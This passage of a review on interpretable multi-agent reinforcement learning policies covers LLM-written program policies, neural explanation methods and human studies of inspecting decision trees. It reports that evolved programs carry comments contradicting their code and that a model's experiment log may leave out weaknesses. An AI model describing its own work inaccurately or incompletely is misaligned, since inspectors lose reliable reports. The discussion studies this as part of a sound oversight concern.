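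One of the games was 100 hands of Leduc poker, a two-player game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The opponents were a program that always calls, one that folds whenever it can, and a near-optimal strategy computed by the CFR+ algorithm. AlphaEvolve's mixture scored 110.3, 42.0 and −4.4 against them. The aggregate score is 44.9, which is the average (49.3) plus the worst result (−4.4).

| Method | Poker, average | Poker, worst result | Poker, aggregate | Rock-paper-scissors, aggregate |
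|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRO with AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | −4.4 | 44.9 | 25.4 |
| CSRO with LinearRefinement | 43.8 | −9.8 | 34.0 | 67.7 |
| CSRO with ZeroShot | 40.4 | −19.6 | 20.7 | 63.5 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 | not applicable |
| Neural baseline | 13.3 | −58.4 | −45.0 | −532.1 |

AlphaEvolve's lead over CFR+ comes entirely from the opponent that always calls, against which CFR+ won only 62.1. CFR+ never adapts to its opponent, so a program that learns from earlier hands has an advantage against such a predictable player. The lead of 5.1 is also only slightly larger than the ±4.1 uncertainty over three runs.

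The neural baseline is a poor measure of what networks can do. It scores hundreds of points below random play in rock-paper-scissors, which suggests that its training failed.

The description of the opponents had a large effect on scores. LinearRefinement's score in rock-paper-scissors rose to 122.1 when the model received the source code of the five most important opponents. With no information about opponents, the ZeroShot programs lost by an average of 614 points to the opponent they did worst against.

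Both games are two-player and zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so the experiments did not test cooperation. CSRO also produces a mixture of programs, from which one is drawn at random for each match, so an expert would have to read every program with a substantial probability.

### Could an expert predict the next move?

Hennes and colleagues print the rock-paper-scissors program with the highest average result. It beat 43 competition programs by an average of 238 points over 1,000 rounds. The program is about 340 lines long, including comments, and contains 32 predictors of the opponent's next move. For example, one predicts that the opponent will repeat its last move, and another looks up what the opponent usually played after its last eight moves.

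Each predictor has a score $s$. After every round, the program multiplies the score by 0.985 and adds 1 if the prediction was correct. The predictors then vote on the opponent's next move, each with weight $s^5$, and the program plays the move that beats the prediction with the greatest total weight.

Raising scores to the fifth power gives successful predictors great influence. A predictor that is always right approaches a score of 66.7, while one that is right a third of the time averages about 22.2. The first predictor has three times the score, so its vote counts 243 times as much. The result is harder to judge by eye when scores are close. For example, a predictor with a score of 30 outvotes two with scores of 25 but loses to three.

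An expert can predict how the program will play against a simple opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, the program will soon play paper nearly every time. To predict its moves against a more complicated opponent, the expert would need all 32 scores and the tables of past moves behind them. One of those tables alone has 6,561 possible sequences of eight moves. The program also breaks ties at random, so even a complete record of the match may not determine its next move.

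In Lipton's terms, this policy is largely decomposable, because each predictor makes sense separately, but nobody could simulate it by hand. A programmer could still save the program's memory and the state of its random number generator, then run it from any point in a match. This replay would show which predictors decided the vote, whereas replaying a neural policy would produce unlabeled numbers.

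### Comments that do not match the code

A hurried reader would probably start with the comments. In the best poker program, the opening comment describes a strategy based on a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent's passivity and aggression. The code has no such parameter. It actually counts how often the opponent folds, calls or raises in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest expected value. For a raise, that value is

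$$p_{\text{fold}} \times \text{pot} + (1 - p_{\text{fold}}) \times \text{value if called}.$$

The comment may be left over from an earlier version. For poker, the model is prompted to make small replacements in existing code, and the score depends only on how well the program plays. A false comment doesn't lower the score, so the search doesn't select against it.

Other comments in the same program are accurate and useful. According to one, the calculation does not account for a further raise by the opponent, a simplification that a poker player would want to test.

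The rock-paper-scissors program has a less visible mismatch. Its comments describe a predictor called `meta_imitation` as the program's "most critical expert". This predictor finds the most successful of five methods for modelling the opponent, assumes that the opponent uses the same method, and predicts the opponent's move accordingly. But for one of the five, called `reactive`, the code stores its records under a single move and then searches for them under a one-item list. Python treats these as different, so the search always fails. Whenever `reactive` is the most successful method, `meta_imitation` makes no prediction.

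Hennes and colleagues describe this predictor as the program's most advanced component and do not mention the fault. The other 31 predictors can still vote, which may be why the program plays so well despite it. The example supports the case for readable policies, since anyone with the listing can find and fix the mistake, although a reader who relied on the comments would miss it.

Experts can therefore use comments as a list of claims to check. Searching the poker program for "bravery" takes seconds and finds the word only in comments. The `reactive` fault is harder to find because each relevant line looks reasonable on its own, so the reader has to compare how the program stores records with how it retrieves them. A domain expert who doesn't program would need help with this.

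### Programs that cooperate

Other researchers have used language models to write policies for cooperative tasks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists several approaches to writing policies as code, including one that turns a model's strategies for repeated social dilemmas into programs. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs for nine small games in a single attempt. The programs did clearly better with partners written in the same attempt than with partners from a separate one.

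In one of their games, for example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light. Bob sees only the light, and the team wins 10 points if he guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he doesn't. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" work equally well, but a team that mixes them always guesses wrong. If both policies are readable programs, an expert can find the clash by comparing two lines. With neural networks, the expert would have to run the agents together.

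In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models up to two hours to write, test and revise each program. The instructions asked for programs that would work with unfamiliar partners, but the models had no access to programs from other runs, and the official test paired each program only with its own partner. One of the models, Claude Fable 5.1, also wrote alternative partners to test its programs against. Each finished program uses only its own agent's observations and memory, and runs without further calls to the model.

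The table compares scores in Hanabi, where the maximum is 25, and in one Overcooked kitchen where only one cook knows which soup to make and the pair must work out a signal during play. "Strangers" are partners from separate runs of the same method.

| Policies | Overcooked, own partner | Overcooked, strangers | Hanabi, own partner | Hanabi, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained with their own partners | 145 | −81 | 24.5 | 15.6 |
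| Neural method that did best with strangers | 4 | 7 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

In this kitchen, the programs perform far better than the networks, but the best networks remain ahead in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues suggest that beliefs that depend on a long history of play are hard to write as code. They closed most of the gap by training a recurrent network partly to imitate a program. The resulting policy is a neural network, so an expert who reads the program is not reading the policy that chooses the actions.

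Some of the cooperative strategies are easy to follow once explained. In one Overcooked program, the cook who knows the recipe signals it by placing markers on counters. If the other cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps despite a complete signal, or adds the wrong ingredient, the program tries another arrangement of markers, up to four times in a run. An inspector can read these limits in the program and test it with a partner who takes 30 steps to respond.

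Finding the strategy in the code is harder, partly because variable names can be as unhelpful as comments. That program stores the current signalling arrangement as `pd` and the number of changes as `flipw`. Another variable, `seen`, holds two counts in one number. A value of 9 means the pot contains two ingredients, one of the first type, because 9 divided by 4 is 2 with a remainder of 1.

These programs averaged from 133 lines for the weakest model to 316 for Claude Fable 5.1, and models that coordinated better generally wrote code with more branches. Chirra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help interpret the programs. A domain expert would probably need similar help, and would then have to check the AI's explanation against the code.

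The models also had to keep a log of their experiments. In one entry, Claude Fable 5.1 recorded that its program still failed with one of the partners it had written, which used the number of markers as the signal. Inspectors could use logs like this as a list of tests, though a model may leave out weaknesses it didn't notice.

A different design puts the whole team into one program. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) applied the cycle of writing, testing and revising described in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) to a game called Cleanup. Ten agents collect apples, which grow only if someone keeps a river clean. An agent loses a point for cleaning, while everyone benefits.

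All ten agents run the same Python function, which takes the agent's number as an input. When Gallego set the goal of helping the worst-off agent, the system usually arrived at a rota based on a formula like this:

$$\text{position} = (\text{agent number} + \lfloor \text{step} / T \rfloor) \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the length of a shift. Suppose there are ten agents, a shift lasts 50 steps, and the agents in positions 0, 1 and 2 clean. Agents 0, 1 and 2 take the first shift, agents 9, 0 and 1 take the second, and so on. After ten shifts, each agent has cleaned for three. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the policies, the worst-off agent earned about 290 points, compared with a loss of 84 to 99 under the original setup. Total reward was only 1% lower than when the system optimised for total reward alone.

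The shared program makes coordination much easier to inspect, because the expert can find the division of labour in one place instead of comparing ten policies. But Gallego's programs can read the full state of the game, so they do not meet the usual requirement that agents act only on their own observations. A rota needs less information, since each agent only has to know its number and the time. If one robot breaks down, its cleaning shift may go uncovered, so an engineer should look for code that handles a missing teammate.

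## Explaining a neural policy without replacing it

Trees, concept layers and programs all require engineers to change the policy before an expert can inspect it. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) recommend studying the trained networks as they are.

Advocates of studying the network directly argue mainly from scale. They say a model that is readable by design is limited in what it can compute, which often lowers performance and may rule out the complex teamwork that makes multi-agent learning worthwhile. They add that methods for copying networks into trees scale poorly to large models and need a lot of computation. Studying the network directly leaves its performance intact and works on systems that are already trained. Engineers might also remove a harmful behavior by editing the network's internal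 activity, without retraining it.

Two results support this view. MAVIPER's predators performed much worse than the networks they copied, and MIXRTs kept up with neural methods by becoming almost unreadable itself. The objection about computation is weaker now that HYDRAVIPER can produce trees for a small task in minutes. Poupart and colleagues also report no experiments and call their research directions speculative, so their case depends on how well the available methods work.

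| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | an observation and the network's decision | a score for each input |
| Shapley values for agents | team scores with different members taking part | each agent's share of the score |
| Attention maps | weights that the network computes as it runs | how much each agent draws on each teammate |
| Probes | recorded hidden states, labelled with a fact of interest | predictions of that fact, and their accuracy |
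| Rule extraction | recorded situations and actions, described in a vocabulary that people choose | if-then rules |
| Behaviour summaries | recorded episodes | an outline of the team's tasks or joint actions |

### Scores for inputs and for agents

When a policy's input is an image, feature attribution usually produces a *saliency map*, a heat map laid over the image. Most experiments with these maps use Atari video games, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In cooperative navigation, the input is 18 numbers, and one simple method is to change each number slightly and record how much the probability of the chosen action changes.

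Suppose an agent moves right and a saliency map gives a teammate's horizontal offset the highest score. The agent could be following the teammate or keeping clear of it, and the score might be the same either way. *MACIE* (2025) makes the related criticism that such maps do not answer counterfactual questions, such as whether the agent would still move right if the teammate were on its other side. An engineer can find out by running the network on the altered observation, and the map at least suggests which input to alter. Few researchers check their maps systematically. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers typically map a few decisions by one agent and judge the maps by eye.

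*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide a team's score among its members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ agents and $v(C)$ is the score group $C$ achieves without the other agents. The formula averages what agent $i$ adds to the score over every order in which the agents could join the team. Seven junctions have 128 possible groups and twenty have more than a million, so *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) estimates the values from random samples. It found that the values measured agents' contributions successfully in two families of simulated tasks, but cannot explain a single episode or justify a particular action.

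Shapley values can also hide how agents depend on each other. If two agents earn a reward of 1 for blocking a gap that either could block alone, each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The values are the same if the gap is so wide that it takes both agents to block it. But if one agent breaks down, the team still earns the full reward in the first case and earns no reward in the second.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a variant that measures how much agents influence one another's decisions. It uses only the agents' policies, so it needs no reward signal.

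### What agents attend to and remember

Many team networks compute attention weights over teammates' messages, and these weights can look like an explanation. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested the weights on simulated teams of three to five robots. In one task, each robot knows its own goal, position and velocity but learns about the others only through messages.

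Kailas and colleagues checked whether the highlighted links were sufficient, meaning that the network's output hardly changes when it receives only those links, and necessary, meaning that the output changes a lot when it receives only the remaining ones. Raw attention weights did worse on the two checks combined than GNNExplainer, a method that searches for the links most informative about the output. The researchers think the attention weights were too noisy.

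They then retrained the networks with a penalty on the *entropy* of the weights, $-\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the weight on agent $j$. Three equal weights have an entropy of 1.10, while weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.39, so the penalty favours concentrated attention. After retraining, raw attention gave the best explanations of the three methods tested. Across nine settings, success rates rose in four and never fell by more than five percentage points. However, engineers have to retrain the network to get this improvement, which removes much of the appeal of direct interpretability.

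A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's hidden state. An engineer could use one to check whether a signal controller's memory tracks how long traffic on the side street has been waiting. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) probed agents that cook in Overcooked with partners of varying speed. Each agent decided whether its partner prepared ingredients or served soup, but its training did not reward it for estimating the partner's speed at either job.

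At the start of an episode, the probes predicted the partner's speed no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent gained experience with the partner. Accuracy was much lower for agents that could not choose the partner's job and so had less use for the information.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the memory, but not that the agent uses it. The agent's behaviour offers some evidence that it does, because when the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the agent usually gave the new partner the other job. But they did not alter the memory to see whether the job assignments would change, a test that Bush and colleagues ran on plans in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues also compared their probe with one that received the raw observation. This stricter comparison helps to check that a probe is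 reading an answer from the memory instead of computing it, which a comparison with random numbers cannot do.

### Rules that fit part of the behaviour

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from recorded behaviour. People first choose a vocabulary, such as the direction and distance of a shelf that is ready for delivery. A program called ILASP then looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the recordings. For one of two robots in a small simulated warehouse, it found this rule among others: go forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north.

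The *activation rate* is the share of an agent's actions that the rules imply, given the situation. It rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end, so even then the rules left most of the robots' behaviour unexplained. The rules fitted shelf loading best and generally fitted less well in larger warehouses.

Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are hard to capture because different ones can have the same effect, as three left turns and one right turn do. Another reason may be that the vocabulary leaves out which way the robot is facing. If "north" is a compass direction, the printed rule applies whether the robot is facing the shelf or facing away from it.

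The activation rate also leaves out situations where the rules imply an action that the agent did not take. An "always go forward" rule, for example, would account for 100% of forward moves. ILASP's search discourages such rules, but a reader could not detect them from the activation rate alone.

Veronese and colleagues also compared different agents' rules in a task much like physical deception. The two defenders' rules disagreed with each other nearly as much as with the adversary's. The researchers think that each defender covers a different landmark, a division of labour that also appeared in MAVIPER's trees. That is plausible, but where the rules fit only part of the behaviour, the difference between two sets of rules may not match the difference between the networks.

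### Summarising an episode as a graph of tasks

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise whole episodes. Their earlier method, in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), charted a team's most probable sequence of tasks, but it assumed central control. Agents that act separately have no shared clock, so nobody may know which of two agents finished its task first. The new method keeps only the orderings that are known:

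1. List the tasks that each agent completed, in order.
2. Make one node for each task and label it with every agent that took part.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one on the same agent's list.
4. Delete any arrow between two tasks that a longer path already connects.

The result is a *Hasse diagram*, a standard way to draw a partial order. In this invented example, robot 1 removes an obstacle, robot 2 checks the stairs, and the two then rescue a victim together. Robot 3 puts out a fire.

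```
start --+--> obstacle (robot 1) --+--> victim (robots 1 and 2)
        |                         |
        +--> stairs (robot 2) ----+
        |
        +--> fire (robot 3)
```

The obstacle and the stairs both come before the rescue, in either order. The fire could come before, between or after the other tasks.

Boggess and colleagues prove that each agent's full list of tasks appears along some path and that no path contradicts the order in which an agent did its tasks. The proof covers only the recorded episode. The method also assumes that each task happens once. If a traffic signal gives green to the main road, then the side street, then the main road again, the arrows form a loop. An engineer would have to number the repeated phases, so the method suits rescues and deliveries better than traffic signals.

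### Asking when, why not and what

To answer questions about a policy, the method simulates many episodes and builds a diagram for each. In the example, the questions and answers might be:

| Question | How the method finds the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim? | finds the shortest logical formula that separates their rescues from the other recorded nodes | The obstacle must be removed and the stairs checked. The fire may need to be put out. |
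| Why don't they rescue the victim when only the obstacle has been removed? | compares the user's situation with successful rescues | The stairs must be checked. The fire may need to be put out. |
| What do the robots do after the stairs are checked? | collects the tasks that directly follow, and those with no known order | They rescue the victim. They may also remove the obstacle and put out the fire. |

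The definite statements in these answers are stronger than the evidence behind them. If the robots happened to remove the obstacle first in every simulation, the method reports that they must, even if they would have rescued the victim with the obstacle in place, because the simulations never tested that situation. For "what" questions, the published procedure lists a task as certain if it comes next in even one episode, so a task that came next once in 100 episodes would be listed as certain. An engineer could correct this by counting the episodes.

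With nine agents and seven tasks, each diagram has 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline that draws a separate graph of task sequences for every agent. This comparison favours the diagrams, because each covers one episode and the baseline covers 100. In this setting, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so the "most frequent" one represents only 1% of the episodes.

In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots' loose timing. An operator would learn little from the answer except that the robots follow no fixed order.

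### What the user studies found

Boggess and colleagues ran two studies with people recruited through university mailing lists. Each participant used both the new method and a baseline. In the first study, 20 people answered questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task must come before another. They read a table of assignments and a list of ordering rules for each of the three most common plans, rather than the diagrams themselves. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. They rated the new summaries higher for completeness, but not significantly higher on the other six qualities, including understanding and trust.

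In the second study, 21 people used answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions to predict the robots' behaviour. They did better with the new answers on all three types of question, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations. They also rated these answers higher on all seven qualities and took no longer to respond.

Part of the second result follows from the study's design, because the baseline's answers left out uncertain tasks and conditions. The longer version of the paper, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), includes a question that asks participants to select every task that "could occur" next. Someone who had seen only the certain tasks would have had little chance of answering it correctly.

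The studies are good evidence that people can understand these answers and that including uncertainty helps. They are weaker evidence that the answers would help experts inspect a policy before deployment, because the participants did not have to find a fault and were probably students (average ages about 23 and 24) rather than rescue workers.

### Turning joint behaviour into a script

Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *MEASE*, summarise actions instead of tasks. Their system records 1,000 episodes, groups similar ones and divides them into time intervals. It keeps the actions that at least two agents share in an interval and merges repeats. For a StarCraft battle in which the team controls four tanks, the result is short enough to read in full:

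| Steps | What the team does |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | moves west, away from the enemy |
| 4–6 | spreads out to the north and south |
| 7–9 | moves west again |
| 10–12 | advances east |
| 13–30 | attacks enemy 1, then 4, then 2, then 3 |

Wai and colleagues tested this summary by having the tanks follow it as a script. The script won 93.2% of battles, compared with 93.7% for the original networks. When the researchers removed the spreading move, the win rate fell to 19.8%, so the script depends on that move.

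A script with fixed timings can work here because the battle varies little. Wai and colleagues rate the randomness of their StarCraft scenarios as low and report no replay results for their other two tasks, where objects start in random places. Equal win rates also do not show that the script and the networks would act alike if an enemy took a new route. The script contains no enemy positions, and the researchers leave adding such information to future work.

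A summary that keeps only shared actions can also omit important ones. In NA²Q's battle, one unit lured enemies around while its teammates fought, and such a summary could leave out that unit's actions.

In a user study, 31 people gave the explanations median ratings of 3.8 to 4.0 out of 5 for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. One statement they rated was that the explanation "contains accurate information", but they could compare the explanation only with the moves in a video, not with the computation that produced them.

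### Clear explanations can be wrong

The *fidelity* of an explanation is how closely it matches what the policy does, which is separate from how clear it is, as the warehouse rules show. In research on language models, a *sparse autoencoder* splits a network's internal activity into features, and a language model then describes each feature in words. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions studies in which randomised baselines scored about as well as real autoencoders on automated tests of how interpretable their features were. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a feature is a real part of the network's reasoning.

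Poupart and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge flaws in saliency maps and other "interpretability illusions", and they call for better tests of explanations because there are no known correct ones to compare them with. A slide presentation of their argument, *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in MADRL*, lists low predictive power as the drawback of studying networks directly. It also describes models that are interpretable by design as "provably safe", which is an overstatement because someone still has to prove that they are safe.

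High average fidelity is not enough, because the errors may occur in the situations that matter most. Farooq and Iqbal's trees nearly always matched their drones' networks, but most of the mismatches in the five-drone team occurred when several drones were close together. As explanations of the networks, those trees would be most likely to mislead an expert about crowded situations.

This gap between explanation and behaviour does not arise when a tree controls the agent, because the tree is the policy. If a junction's tree has no test on waiting time, waiting time cannot affect the junction's decisions, even in situations that nobody simulated. A low attribution score for waiting time in a neural network applies only to the decisions that someone examined.

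Proponents of direct interpretability can reply that this certainty applies to a different and perhaps weaker policy. MAVIPER's defending agents, for example, covered both targets less often than the networks they copied. Test results for the network don't carry over to the tree, so engineers have to test the tree from the beginning. If the network avoids more collisions than the best available tree, replacing it could make the system less safe.

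This reply is strong when the tree is clearly worse or the network is already in service. It is weaker for the Ingolstadt corridor, where HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues than the networks. The reply also doesn't make explanations of the network more accurate. If the network must stay in use, engineers can use explanations to decide what to test. For example, if one junction's network gives heavy weight to messages from another, they could cut that link in simulation and see whether traffic backs up.

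## Whether people and proofs find faults in readable policies

When a tree controls an agent, anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy itself. That helps an inspector only if readers notice what is wrong, and experiments on this are much rarer than methods for producing trees. The experiments also test different tasks under the single word "interpretable". With the small tree for a main road and a side street, an engineer might want to:

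- *predict* an action: which road gets the green light when four vehicles are queuing on the main road and one on the side street?
- *judge* the policy: can the side street ever wait more than two minutes?
- *repair* it: which new test would limit the wait, and would adding it cause other trouble?

A reader can predict the policy's action in a given situation by following the decision tree once from root to leaf. Judging the policy requires considering every situation the junction could reach, and repairing it requires judging the changed policy again. Someone who predicts every action correctly could still miss that traffic on the side street may wait forever.

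### Predicting the next action

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a neural network and a *rule list*, which is a tree where every "yes" leads straight to an action. For each policy, the participants worked out what the agent would do in five situations and then rated how easy the policy was to follow. They rated the tree and the rule list clearly higher than the network and finished faster with both.

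Silva and colleagues simplified the network in this test by reducing its weights to two possible values so that people could do the arithmetic. When participants saw the real network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task, even though that network had no hidden layer and was far smaller than the policies in most multi-agent work. The study is good evidence that small trees are quicker and less frustrating to use. But it reports ratings and times, not how many predictions were right, so it doesn't show how accurately people read the trees.

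In a larger study, *ReShap* (November 2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao copied networks that play Atari games into trees and asked 50 people to work out a tree's action in four situations from Ms. Pac-Man, a single-agent game. The paper charts the answers, response times and trust ratings but does not state an overall accuracy. The study did not compare the tree with another kind of policy.

The inputs were 16 numbers from a neural image processor, with names such as "Feature 12". In one question, Feature 12 is 6,892.5, Feature 4 is 765.0 and Feature 2 is 6,187.5. The tree printed in the paper does not fit these questions because it first tests Feature 13, for which they give no value. The questions match the tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a forerunner that tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In that tree,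 the reader checks that Feature 12 is below 14,173.3, Feature 4 is below 2,304.7 and Feature 2 is below 6,694.6, and arrives at action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can answer that question without knowing what Ms. Pac-Man is. This is simulatability in its narrowest form, and knowing about mazes or ghosts doesn't help a domain expert judge whether Feature 12 should be below 14,173.3. The printed trees are also cut to depth three for legibility, while the game scores in *ReShap* come from the full trees.

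In a harder version of the task, people predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from what they have learned about it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this with 90 people and three scenarios built in StarCraft II. The method copies the agent's policy into a decision tree with only as many leaves as there are actions. It combines the tests on the relevant path with a hand-made diagram of causes and effects, and adds a prediction of what the current action will make possible later. An explanation might be that the agent is training marines because it has fewer than 18 units, and that this will enable an attack.

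Participants watched clips, asked "why" and "why not" questions, and then predicted the next action in four new clips. In a battle task, correct answers rose from 38% without explanations to 60% with them, and in a rescue task they rose from 62% to 80%. In a building task shared with the agent, participants chose their own best next action, and correct answers rose from 46% to 81%. Simpler causal explanations did about as well in the battle and rescue tasks (the differences were not statistically significant), but much worse in the building task, at 50%.

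So people can learn to predict what an agent will do from explanations based on a small tree, and knowing the purpose of an action seems to help most when they have to work alongside the agent. But the participants never saw the tree itself, and the agent still followed its original policy.

Because such studies are expensive, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed two measurements that need no human participants. They rewrote small policies as plain code that runs one operation at a time, then measured how long the code takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. They used the time as a proxy for the effort of working out one action, and the size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. This is a sensible way to compare thousands of policies, and the results broadly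 agree with earlier user studies. But a tree that leaves a side street on red forever is smaller and faster than one with a waiting limit, so it would score better on both measurements.

### Judging whether anything can go wrong

The most direct test of human judgement used written specifications, not learned policies. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a grid-based game of capture the flag, in which the blue team must reach a flag and carry it home without running into red agents. Each case paired a starting position with a specification in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true throughout a period or at some point in it. Participants had to decide whether *every* plan that met the specification would win.

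An invented example shows how easily a reader can go wrong:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(\text{blue is at the flag}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(\text{blue is at home})$$

The symbol $\mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}$ means "at some step from 0 to 20". The specification is invalid because it permits a plan that does not win. Blue can meet both conditions by starting at home, walking to the flag and staying there. A reader will probably picture blue fetching the flag and returning, which also meets both conditions but does win.

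Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. They judged 30 cases each and got an average of 13.6 right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one would have scored about 50%.

Many participants leaned towards approval. They were more often right than wrong about valid specifications, but the reverse was true for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. This error is especially serious in a safety inspection because the reader approves rules that should fail.

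Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the text but were not measurably more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, though all the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols).

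Familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, helped a little. The 13 participants who knew the subject well were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Thirteen people are too few to say much about specialists in general, but the result is a reason not to treat an expert's confidence as evidence that a policy is safe.

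This may carry over only partly to learned policies, because a specification permits many plans, while a tree with one action per leaf fixes the action in each situation. A reader can trace the tree from a given starting point, as with the agent that circled landmark A, which is probably easier than imagining every permitted plan. But when traffic is random or a partner is unpredictable, the reader again has many possible futures to consider. An engineer who traces one rush hour in which the side street gets its green light has checked only one of them, as Siu and colleagues' participants seem to have done when they found one winning plan.

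The participants were also new to the task and had no simulator. Siu and colleagues propose showing example runs beside the rules, asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is, and training inspectors to look for broken rules, as auditors learn to do. An inspection could apply this last idea by asking the engineer to produce a sequence of traffic in which someone waits more than two minutes. Failing to find one would not prove the junction safe, but the request would at least start the engineer looking for faults.

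Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, but none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

### Repairing a partner between games

Paleja and colleagues went a step further and let people change the policy. Fifty participants each played four games of Overcooked with an AI partner in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other. In the other, they could work alone or share ingredients for more valuable soups. Ten people were assigned to each kind of partner:

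| Partner | Between games | Clear improvement over four games in the open kitchen? |
|---|---|---|
| Editable tree | the participant changed the tree | yes |
| Self-adjusting tree | the AI retrained for five minutes on recent play, then showed its tree | yes |
| Visible tree | the participant looked at the unchanged tree | no |
| Hidden tree | the participant saw only a pause screen | no |
| Neural network | the participant saw only a pause screen | no |

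The editor let participants add or remove tests, choose different features and change the actions at the leaves, with the tree limited to a depth of four. They could take as long as they liked, and then tried out their changes immediately by playing with the edited partner.

In the open kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it and those who never saw it. Only looking at the tree brought no measurable benefit over not seeing it. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit, but the result is still evidence against the idea that displaying a policy is enough to improve teamwork.

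In the kitchen with the barrier, no group improved significantly over the four games, and editing gave no significant advantage. But several participants who edited beat the neural group's best scores in their third or fourth game, which suggests that some people were good at editing. Participants who knew decision trees well improved more in the open kitchen. Opinions of the editor varied widely. Its usability score averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and Paleja and colleagues count anything below 35 as poor.

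Neural partners gave the highest scores overall. They beat all four kinds of tree partner in the kitchen with the barrier, and all but the editable trees in the open kitchen. But the trees started out much weaker than the networks, so it is still unknown whether people could improve a tree that started out as good as the network.

Every group in the open kitchen also scored well below 408, the score of the two simple scripted cooks that shared ingredients. This shows that a short handwritten rule can contain a strategy that neither the training nor the editing produced, which is a reason to ask an expert to write down the obvious approach before training begins. The 408 came from two programs playing together, so it doesn't show what a person would score with a scripted partner.

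These participants were trying to get a better teammate, and nobody had planted a fault in the policy. Their average age was 24, and they had played only a short tutorial beforehand. The study is therefore better evidence that ordinary users can adapt a readable policy than that a specialist can remove a dangerous error from one.

### Letting a solver look for the fault

A computer can keep searching after it finds one winning plan. Bastani and colleagues, who developed VIPER partly so that computers could check policies, checked a tree that plays a simplified version of Pong. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom. The tree had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves).

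They wanted to prove that the paddle never misses. An endless game has no last step to check, so they proved a claim about one cycle instead: if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. The number 40 is twice the height of the screen divided by the ball's lowest vertical speed, which is 1. Once the ball is back in the upper half, the same claim applies again, and so on for as long as the game lasts. In symbols, the claim is

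$$\Big(s_0 \in Y_0 \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40}\phi_t\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \bigvee_{t=1}^{40}\big(s_t \in Y_0\big).$$

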